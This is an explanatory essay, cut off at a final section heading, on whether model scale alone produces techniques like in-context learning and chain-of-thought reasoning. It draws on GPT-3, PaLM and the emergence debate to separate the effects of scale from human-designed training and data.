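# Whether scale alone lets AI models acquire techniques that people once designed by hand

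## What the question means and how an answer can be measured

Large language models are programs that generate text. Since 2020, they have improved because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text, and because researchers invented techniques for getting better results from them. Models now seem to use many of those techniques by default. Step-by-step reasoning is a clear example. In 2022, people got better answers to word problems by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt (the text the user gives the model), which led the model to write out its own intermediate steps before answering. Researchers named this chain-of-thought prompting. Today's leading models write out such steps without being asked.

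One explanation is that bigger models acquired the technique through scale alone, and that methods designed by hand are stopgaps that more computation will replace. Another is that researchers moved the technique out of the prompt and into the training, where users no longer see it. If scale is enough, progress should follow spending on chips, and any competitor with enough chips should catch up before long. If people have to keep inventing techniques, a lab with better ideas can stay ahead of one with a bigger budget, and a shortage of ideas can slow everybody down.

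### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For each passage in the training data, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the developers have a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

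Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use this rule for their estimates in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 175 billion by 300 billion gives a little over 3e23 FLOP (3 followed by 23 zeros).

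Strictly, "scale alone" means more computation, data and parameters, with the training recipe otherwise unchanged. The recipe is everything else that developers decide before the run: the architecture (how the parameters connect), the optimiser (the rule for updating them), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage) and other settings.

Post-training then alters the weights further. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and developers grade the attempts and adjust the weights so that whatever led to a high grade becomes more likely. This can take very little computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early version trained to follow instructions, took about 0.3% as much computation as the original training.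 Yet on three benchmarks, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Someone who compared the two without knowing their sizes could easily have attributed the smaller model's better results to scale.

### Four ways a technique stops being hand-designed

A technique that people once had to supply can become unnecessary to supply by any of four routes:

1. It appears in a larger model trained the same way. Developers add computation, data and parameters, and a behaviour that the smaller model lacked turns up in the bigger one.
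2. The model picks it up from its context. Somebody puts examples or instructions in the prompt and the model applies them with no change to its weights, which is in-context learning.
3. People design a new training procedure that instils it. Users need not ask for the technique, because a developer has trained the model to use it.
4. Models find it while doing engineering work. A developer sets a model to improve a piece of training code, say, and the model arrives at an improvement that no person proposed.

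A technique comes from scale alone, in the full sense, only if it appears in a larger model trained the same way as before. Learning from context counts in part, because the ability to use examples may come from scale but somebody still has to write the examples. A new training procedure is still human design, applied to training instead of to the technique itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accordingly treats OpenAI's first reasoning models (models trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer) as an advance in software, like a change of architecture. Discoveries made by models are harder to classify, but they don't come from scale alone either. A model may be able to make them because of its size, but a person chose the goal and the test for improvement, and the discovery then changes how the next model is trained.

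### The trouble with later training data

Suppose that a large model from 2025 reasons step by step without being prompted to, and a smaller one from 2021 does not. The models differ in their training text as well as their size. By 2025 the web contained the papers that introduced the technique, tutorials on how to use it, and many step-by-step answers written by earlier models. A base model trained to predict such text will reproduce the habit. A technique that seems to emerge from scale may therefore have been copied from the people who designed it, and this is the main confound in the subject.

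It also means that more data counts as scale only when it is more of the same sort of data. Epoch AI describes a move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text (text that models generate), which developers choose to get good results on particular tasks. Epoch AI also reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although training the two took the same amount of computation. More computation therefore cannot explain the difference, but a better recipe, better data or better post-training could, and the comparison does not show which of these contributed.

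A much cleaner test compares models of several sizes trained on the same text. GPT-3 was one such family. Google's PaLM, from 2022, was another, with models from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, all trained on 780 billion tokens. If a behaviour appears only in the largest model of a family, newer text cannot be the reason. Comparisons between current commercial models are rarely this well controlled, because developers change size, data and training recipe together and often don't disclose even the amount of computation used.

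A model that reasons in steps after training on old text has still learned from human examples, because textbooks were full of worked solutions long before anybody asked a language model for one. But nobody has told the model, or trained it, to use those examples in this way.

### Three views of what scale can do

The best-known case against hand-designed methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods which exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton found a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that when a researcher's computer is fixed,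 adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system, and in the short run it always helps. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available, and by then the added knowledge tends to get in the way.

Sutton's claim is narrower than the claim that scale is enough. He credits search and learning, both of which people had to invent, and he grants that even modern computer vision networks keep the notion of convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image), which somebody had to build in. He wants researchers to build in methods that can discover things, and to leave out what researchers have already discovered. This allows for new training procedures, as long as they are general. His evidence comes from a handful of fields picked with hindsight, and a forecaster can't use it to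 predict when any particular technique will become redundant.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In his strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. His main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though OpenAI had not designed it to do so.

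Branwen argues that predicting text can lead to something like reasoning, and he does so by tracking how a model's error, measured in bits per character, falls as it learns. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter occurs gets down to about 5, one that knows words and punctuation gets to between 3 and 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. If a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" learns to get the pronoun right every time, its error falls by less than 0.02 bits. Because fixing mistakes that any reader would notice lowers the error so little, the last few tenths of a bit must depend on learning many things, including cause and effect and how to keep track of who in a story is dead. Once a model has made the easier improvements, it can get better at prediction only by learning these.

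Branwen acknowledged that the process might need more text than exists or a different architecture, or that the model might keep learning facts without ever learning to reason. He thought that GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalled that he had once believed algorithms mattered more than computation, and that GPT-3 was the crucial test that changed his mind. But he admitted in 2020 that he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that the new ability would appear at the scale it did. This is a serious limitation, because scaling curves can be used to predict how far a model's error will fall, but not which techniques it will acquire as a result. A weaker hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to the lab DeepMind, is that people must still find the right algorithm for each part of an intelligent system, and that large amounts of computation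 help them search for it.

Branwen credited Ilya Sutskever, among others at OpenAI, with believing in scale before most people did. In November 2025 Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Text for pre-training (the next-token stage that produces a base model) is finite. Reinforcement learning can use plenty of computation, but developers have to decide what to train on, which was hardly an issue in pre-training. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments, which are tasks for the model to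 practise on along with a means of grading it, and he suspected that those teams take inspiration from the tests on which they would like to score well. He saw a more basic fault in the models themselves, which generalise much worse than people do.

The interview gave some listeners the impression that Sutskever thought scaling was finished. Three days later he clarified that he expected the current approach to keep improving without stalling, but with "something important" still missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He has not disclosed what that is. His company has less computation than its largest rivals and is betting on research, so he has a stake in being right.

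All three writers think more computation helps, but they disagree about how often someone has to find a new way to use it. Sutskever told Patel that when a lab finds an entirely different way to train models, it becomes ambiguous whether to call the result scaling or just a better use of resources. The strict definition of scale alone removes this ambiguity, because it counts any change in the training procedure as human design, however much computation then goes into it.

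### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a technique with scale requires measuring both in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. They measure the performance of models trained with the same computation, C, with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the computation that a model without the technique would need to match the one that has it. The gain is C′ divided by C.

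The same calculation works for two training recipes. If recipe A needs 1e24 FLOP to reach some score and recipe B needs 2.5e23, the gain from switching to B is 1e24 / 2.5e23 = 4. As long as that factor stays the same, training with recipe B on 1e24 FLOP gives the same result as training with recipe A on 4e24.

The factor often changes with the size of the run, which makes its definition ambiguous, as Davidson and colleagues point out. Suppose that recipe B at 2.5e23 FLOP matches recipe A at 1e24, but that B at 1e24 matches A at 8e24. A lab with 1e24 FLOP available would need eight times as much compute to get B's result with A, but it could use B to reproduce A's result with a quarter of that 1e24 FLOP. Both factors, eight and four, are correct, so a stated gain means little without the size of the run and the direction of the comparison.

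Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on two sets of mathematical word problems, because the prompt helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than enlarging it to 540 billion parameters did. They found smaller gains with more recent models on different tests. The newer models may already do some of this reasoning without the prompt, which would lower the gain, since a prompt that adds nothing has a gain of 1. The change of tests could explain the smaller gains equally well.

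The measure has other weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. InstructGPT's gain is above 3,900 for following instructions, but it shows no gain on many standard language benchmarks. A huge gain may mean only that extra computation does little to improve results on that test. If a plain model cannot do a task at all, as with some tasks that need tools, there is no C′ to estimate.

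For whole models, the gain also combines the effects of algorithms and data. The Epoch AI post guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. The post doubts that changes in the algorithms produced all of that reduction. Better data probably accounts for much of it, along with improvements whose gain grows with scale.

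A compute-equivalent gain therefore measures how large an improvement is, not where it came from. Users no longer have to prompt a reasoning model to work step by step, but its developers have to find suitable problems, build a way to grade the answers and decide what earns a reward. The question of what people still had to design also applies to every other technique that large models now seem to acquire automatically.

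## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Until about 2020, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for a particular job, which means training it further on examples of that job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In a separate field, meta-learning, researchers designed procedures for learning a task from only a handful of examples. In one version, they chose ordinary training steps as the way to learn each new task, and an outer round of training only tuned that procedure, by searching for starting weights from which a few steps were enough.

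With in-context learning, a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt instead of from further training. The case that this ability came from scale is stronger than for any other technique that people once had to supply.

### What GPT-3 showed across eight sizes

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and named the largest GPT-3. The models had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, and all of them trained on the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Batch sizes and learning rates varied with model size, but the comparison is still close to a strict test of scale alone. Only parameters and computation increased, because the smallest model trained on as much text as the largest.

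The team tested each model under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contained at most a written instruction. A one-shot prompt added one example with its answer. A few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the models could process at once, typically 10 to 100. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster.

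Individual results vary a lot around the averages. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples, then the percentage with them. TriviaQA and WebQuestions are sets of factual questions, and in LAMBADA the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

| Test | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.2 / 7.0 | 19.7 / 32.1 | 41.8 / 57.5 | 64.3 / 71.2 |
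| WebQuestions | 1.8 / 5.5 | 4.6 / 19.6 | 8.2 / 33.5 | 14.4 / 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7 / 22.0 | 63.6 / 57.0 | 72.5 / 81.3 | 76.2 / 86.4 |

On WebQuestions, examples helped far more than size. The 760-million-parameter model got 15.9% with 64 examples, which beats GPT-3 without any. GPT-3 is 230 times bigger and took about 230 times as much computation to train, so the examples had a compute-equivalent gain of over 200 on this test. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model with examples still did worse than GPT-3 without them, which puts the gain there below 14. Format may explain much of the difference. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training text. If so, the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer would be marked correct.

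LAMBADA gives the clearest sign that the ability to use examples grows with model size. A passage can often continue in several sensible ways, and a model cannot tell that the test requires exactly one word. The team therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. With several of these in the prompt, GPT-3 gained 10 points, while the smallest model lost about 20. A single example lowered scores at every size.

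Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, whereas GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 probably had not memorized the answers. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also included failing to carry a one, which would not happen if it were recalling stored answers.

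These scores don't show whether the model learned the task from the prompt or recognised a task it had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues thought that both happen, depending on the task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training, so a few pairs of sentences in the prompt can only indicate that the user wants a translation. Their best evidence that the model can learn from the prompt is a set of artificial word puzzles. In one, the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in web text, although the team could not rule it out.

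On some tasks, size made little or no difference:

- No model could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 managed 0.4% after a hundred examples. The models process text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so they have no direct access to the letters.
- On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, the same as guessing. The team tried several wordings of the prompt and none helped.
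- On ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another and was built to be hard for language models, all seven smaller models stayed at chance. GPT-3 got almost halfway from chance to the best fine-tuned result on one of the three rounds.

The last two involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's architecture might explain the weak results, since each position can use only the text before it, and models that use the text on both sides do well on such tasks after fine-tuning. If so, a design decision limited the model's performance, and a 1,400-fold increase in parameters barely made up for it.

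In 2020, fine-tuning could still outperform examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests that includes WiC, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did slightly better than BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, which scored 69.0.

OpenAI had some reason to expect the improvement. GPT-2 could already do a little in-context learning, though it got only 4% on one set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues argued that the ability might grow with scale because prediction error was falling smoothly, but they had no estimate of how much it would grow.

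### How attention can carry out a step of learning

If the weights stay fixed, any learning has to happen as the model processes the prompt. In 2022 two groups proposed that a trained Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, contains a learning algorithm and runs it on the examples. The simplest version of this claim takes a few lines to derive.

Suppose that the prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) and that the task is linear regression. The learner looks for weights w such that w · x_i comes close to y_i for every pair. (Both w and x_i can be lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up.) The squared error is

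L(w) = ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly changes w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction is the negative of the gradient, and the gradient is

Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

If the learner starts from w = 0, the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for a new input x_q is

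w · x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention layer, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions in the text, can compute the same thing. It computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from each example, and a third list, a query, from the new case. In a simplified form called linear attention, the layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. If training has set the layer's weights so that the key is x_i, the value is y_i, the query is x_q and the output is scaled by η, the layer outputs η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q). This is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent, and the layer produces it without computing w.

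For the pairs 1→2 and 2→4, with η = 0.2, the sum of y_i x_i is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so the weight goes from 0 to 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. The attention layer instead multiplies the new input by each of the two keys, which gives 3 and 6, and then computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

The learning rate in this example happens to suit the pairs chosen. If the second pair were 3→6, the rule would still be to double the input, but the same η would produce a weight of 4 and predict 12 for an input of 3, instead of 6. A single layer takes only one step at a fixed rate, so the best training can do is find a rate that works well on average over many problems. Extra layers can take further steps.

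Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, then tested whether training would produce such a layer. They trained a layer on artificial regression problems, each with ten examples generated by a random linear rule, and never repeated a problem. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights also matched those derived in the proof. When the test inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step made equally large errors.

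Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues closely matched these models' results with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs between steps.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked with ordinary Transformers of up to 16 layers, which they trained on lists of 40 examples. They compared the models' predictions with those of several textbook methods:

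- A model with one layer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor.
- Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting line while penalising large weights.
- Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which finds the best fit with no penalty.

Adding random noise to the examples made the large models behave like ridge regression with the penalty that statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise. The researchers could also read an estimate of the least-squares weights from the model's internal activations, most accurately around the twelfth layer.

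The effect of depth is a small, clear example of scale changing the technique a model learns. With the same training objective and kind of data, models with more layers learned a better algorithm. But people had made this unusually easy by training the models only on regression problems, already set out as lists of examples, and scoring them on exactly the skill under study.

### Whether large language models do the same

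GPT-3 is very different from these small models, and von Oswald and colleagues restricted their findings to small Transformers and simple regression. One difference is that real language models don't use linear attention. They pass the dot products through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so the layer returns a weighted average of the values. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't be 6, so the model would have to rescale the result somewhere else. When von Oswald and colleagues put softmax back in, they still found a resemblance to gradient descent, but it was weaker.

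The derivation also needs each input and its answer to be in the same token, whereas in text the answer comes after the question. The researchers found a possible solution by training a two-layer model on separate tokens. The first layer learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, and the second then took one gradient step. Training took about ten times as long. In a rival explanation that also involves copying, attention finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeats what came next. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that this could be a special case of their mechanism.

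Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued against this view in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They pointed out that even if some set of weights can imitate gradient descent, training on ordinary text may not produce such weights, and the view explains GPT-3 only if it does. Dai and colleagues had claimed something like this about language models in 2023, when they described in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning.

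Part of the objection concerns the weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an openly available model from Meta, von Oswald's construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices to be zero. Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries close to zero. This counts against that construction more than against the general idea, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so a model could do the same calculation with much denser matrices. Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, another open model, through part of its training. Its ability to classify news articles from examples hardly changed while its weights kept changing, so any explanation has to work for a whole range of weights.

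Their argument about the order of the examples is harder to answer. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news articles in ten different orders, the probabilities it assigned to possible answers shifted, which rules out an exact match with the standard algorithm. Gradient descent that processes examples one at a time does depend on their order. However, when the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by gradient descent and compared the results with in-context learning, the two behaved differently across data sets and numbers of examples. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

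Small Transformers learn to run gradient descent on their prompts when researchers train them on suitable problems. But there is no good evidence that large language models use this algorithm to work out what a user's examples have in common. They may use something messier, or different methods for different tasks. This uncertainty about the mechanism doesn't change GPT-3's results with the word puzzles.

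### The kind of text that produces it

Ordinary text does not consist of lists of regression problems, so some other property of it must make a model more likely to learn from context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the statistics of the training data to identify that property (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022).

In-context learning emerged when items came in bursts and when many of them were rare. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed with context. Language has all of these properties. The name of a small-town mayor may occur a dozen times in one article and then not again for a million pages, and "the defendant" refers to a different person in every trial. A model gains little by storing a fixed fact about either. It can predict the next word better by using the earlier part of the passage, and a model that has learned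 to do this can also do it with a user's examples.

Memorising is still useful for common items. Chan and colleagues found that a single model could both memorise and learn from context if its training data followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this pattern.

They also found that the right data was not enough. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, did not develop in-context learning when trained on the same kind of data as Transformers that did. The architecture, which people designed, is therefore part of the explanation. OpenAI's staff also prepared GPT-3's data. They filtered web pages by their similarity to high-quality text, removed near-duplicates and included the better sources out of proportion to their size. They did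 this to improve the quality of the text, however, and the burstiness and rare words were already present in human writing.

### Limits of learning from the prompt

A model loses anything it picks up from a prompt when the prompt is gone, because its weights have not changed. The length of the prompt also limits how much the model can pick up. GPT-3 had room for a hundred short examples at most. Brown and colleagues found that more examples were usually but not always better, so where they could, they tried several numbers of examples on a separate set of questions before choosing one. The sensitivity to order that Shen and colleagues measured is also a practical weakness, since two users who give the same examples in different orders can get different answers.

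Small models can have trouble even when the examples show the reasoning as well as the answer. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, gave such prompts to 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On a test of common-sense questions, models with more than 1.6 billion parameters did much better than those with fewer than 1.5 billion, except in the OpenELM family. On artificial logic problems, the threshold depended on the rule of deduction. It was between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters for proof by cases, and between 1.5 and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction.

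The 1.6 billion threshold is not universal. The models came from six families with different training data, and only some had been instruction-tuned. The newer families also tended to have better data, so size is only one of several possible causes, and the exception of OpenELM suggests that other factors matter too. In the GPT-3 family, where data and training recipe were almost constant, the threshold varied by task. Examples began to help on WebQuestions at 125 million parameters but did not help on ANLI until 175 billion.

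Hsiao and Dutta then fine-tuned six of the smallest models, each with at most 355 million parameters, on about 1,600 worked logic problems. The models became much better at four of the six rules of deduction, even with no examples in the prompt. A modest amount of task-specific training thus taught these models what a larger model could learn from its prompt. Fine-tuning is the older method, and it still requires somebody to assemble a new data set for each kind of problem.

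### What came from scale and what people supplied

GPT-3's developers did not write a procedure for learning from examples or train the model separately to do it. The ability grew with model size across a family of models trained on the same data with nearly the same recipe. The ability was also general. The same weights could be used for trivia, arithmetic and unscrambling words, whereas earlier developers would have needed a data set and a fine-tuned model for each. By the strict definition, the growth of this ability is an effect of scale alone.

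Scale does not explain why in-context learning exists, because bigger models could only strengthen something that the design and the data had already made possible. People invented the Transformer, and a recurrent network trained on the same kind of data might never have developed the ability. People also wrote the data, but not for this purpose, so in-context learning differs from a behaviour that a model copies from tutorials. GPT-3's web text dated from 2016 to 2019, before there was a literature on how to prompt large models, and it could not have included instructions for learning from a list of scrambled words.

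People still had to do some of the work. The examples for LAMBADA were useful only after someone had turned it into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and someone had to choose how many examples to include. For multiple-choice tests, the team also adjusted how they scored the possible answers wherever this improved the results on practice questions. Scale removed the need to collect thousands of examples and train a new model, but the user had to decide what the task was and find a few examples that made it clear.

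## Step-by-step reasoning, from written prompt to default behaviour

The examples that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 consisted of questions and answers. Chain-of-thought prompting puts the working in between.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote worked solutions to eight word problems and put them at the top of the prompt. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. They first wrote that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven, then gave the answer. Language models tend to continue a text in the style in which it began, so the models also wrote out their steps when given a new question.

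The main test was GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. The largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of them when prompted with ordinary examples and 56.9% when prompted with worked examples, slightly above the previous record of 55%. A version of GPT-3 had set that record using fine-tuning for the task and a verifier to check its answers, whereas PaLM had no fine-tuning.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that models of different sizes solved. LaMDA is an earlier Google model, and the GPT-3 models here are versions that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions.

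| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The smallest models did worse with the steps than without them. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, but in their own results it also helped the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. That model tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step problems. On problems that needed only one step, even the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the steps.

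To find out why the steps helped, the team tried three substitutes on the largest LaMDA, which scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones:

- An equation on its own before the answer gave 5.4%. The problems were too wordy for the model to translate into an equation in one go.
- A row of dots before the answer gave 6.4%. The dots gave the model more tokens, and so more computation, but nothing to build on.
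- The same reasoning placed after the answer gave 6.1%, so the examples did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge.

The model therefore seems to need to write out its intermediate results so that it can use them to predict what comes next. The row of dots is the weakest of these controls because it was only as long as the equation, much shorter than a written solution.

The benefit remained when different people wrote the solutions, including crowd workers with no background in machine learning. Some tasks still required skill in writing the prompt. Two members of the team failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

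### One sentence instead of eight examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." They then fed the model's reasoning back to it with a second prompt to get the final answer.

On GSM8K, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 10.4% when prompted for the answer directly and 40.7% with the added sentence. Eight worked examples raised the same model's score to 48.7%, so the sentence alone produced about four-fifths of that gain. Eight examples without the working raised it only to 15.6%. Adding the sentence raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. The exact wording made a large difference, small models again gained nothing, and the sentence did not help on tests of common sense.

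A five-word sentence contains no method for the model to copy, so the eight examples had mostly prompted the model to start doing something it could already do. In-context learning contributed less to chain-of-thought prompting than the first results suggested.

Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that developers had published little about their training data, so someone might have trained the models to reason this way. But the sentence also worked on the original GPT-3, which had no post-training and whose web text ended in 2019. This is good evidence that the ability did not depend on copying the technique from the people who named it.

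### Why small models got worse

Wei and colleagues found that small models imitating worked solutions wrote fluent but illogical steps, repeated themselves or never arrived at an answer. They were also poor at simple arithmetic. Small models often failed even when a task required only repeating the steps of the examples with new names, such as joining the last letters of a first name and a surname.

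The team also read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20, left out a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The 540-billion-parameter version fixed a substantial share of each kind. One problem was to find how many six-inch pieces Tracy could cut from four feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

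Errors of this kind multiply along a chain. Suppose that a problem takes four steps and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem with probability p⁴:

- If p is 45%, it solves 4% of problems.
- If p is 74%, it solves 30%.
- If p is 87%, it solves 57%.

These are PaLM's three scores in the table, rounded. The values of p were chosen to fit them, and real problems vary in length, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how written steps can hurt a weak model, since each step is another chance to go wrong. If the model can get 5% of the answers right by guessing directly, steps help only once p exceeds about 47%. The prompt can therefore go from useless to very useful without any sudden change inside the model.

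### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Chain-of-thought reasoning became a standard example.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the way researchers score tests. If a test accepts only a completely correct sum, a model that gets most of the digits right scores the same as one that gets none. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three scored addition by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the models improved gradually with size.

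*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the argument in general form. Let a model's underlying skill grow smoothly with its size s, for instance as

z = a log s + b

and let the test record only whether z is above some pass mark. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although z itself has no jump anywhere.

GSM8K is a test of this type, since it scores only the final answer. PaLM's score with worked steps rose steadily with each roughly eightfold increase in size, by 26 points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 27 from 62 to 540 billion. GPT-3's rise from 2.4% to 46.9% looks more sudden, but the larger model is 26 times the size of the smaller one, with no model in between. Kojima and colleagues also point out that the models differ in more than size, since OpenAI had fine-tuned the largest on data up to June 2021 and the smaller ones only on data up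 to October 2019.

The choice of metric does not explain every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of exam questions. As well as marking each answer right or wrong, it measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The improvement still began only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

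In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to do addition, changing the random seed between runs, and scored each model on a continuous scale by its worst error on any one token. The models still fell into separate clusters, so otherwise identical training sometimes produced the skill and sometimes did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some of the reported cases but not all. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

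Both sides agree that bigger models do better, and Schaeffer said so to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. They disagree about whether anyone could have predicted a given improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues help forecasters less than they seem to, because a smooth curve for single steps is useful only to someone who already knows that step-by-step prompts exist and roughly how reliable a step must be before those prompts improve results. Hardly anyone was measuring that in 2021.

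### Reasoning that nobody asked for

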